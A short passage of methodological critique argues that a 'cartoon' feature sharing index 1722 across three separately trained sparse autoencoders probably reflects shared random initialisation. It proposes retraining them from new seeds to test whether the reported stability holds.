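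The results of Tinaz and colleagues may hide this dependence. Their "cartoon" feature is number 1722 in all three autoencoders, although they trained each one separately for its own timestep. With 5,120 features, this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three autoencoders probably started from the same random weights, which would make their features look more stable than they are. Retraining them from new seeds and repeating the interventions would show how much of the result still holds.
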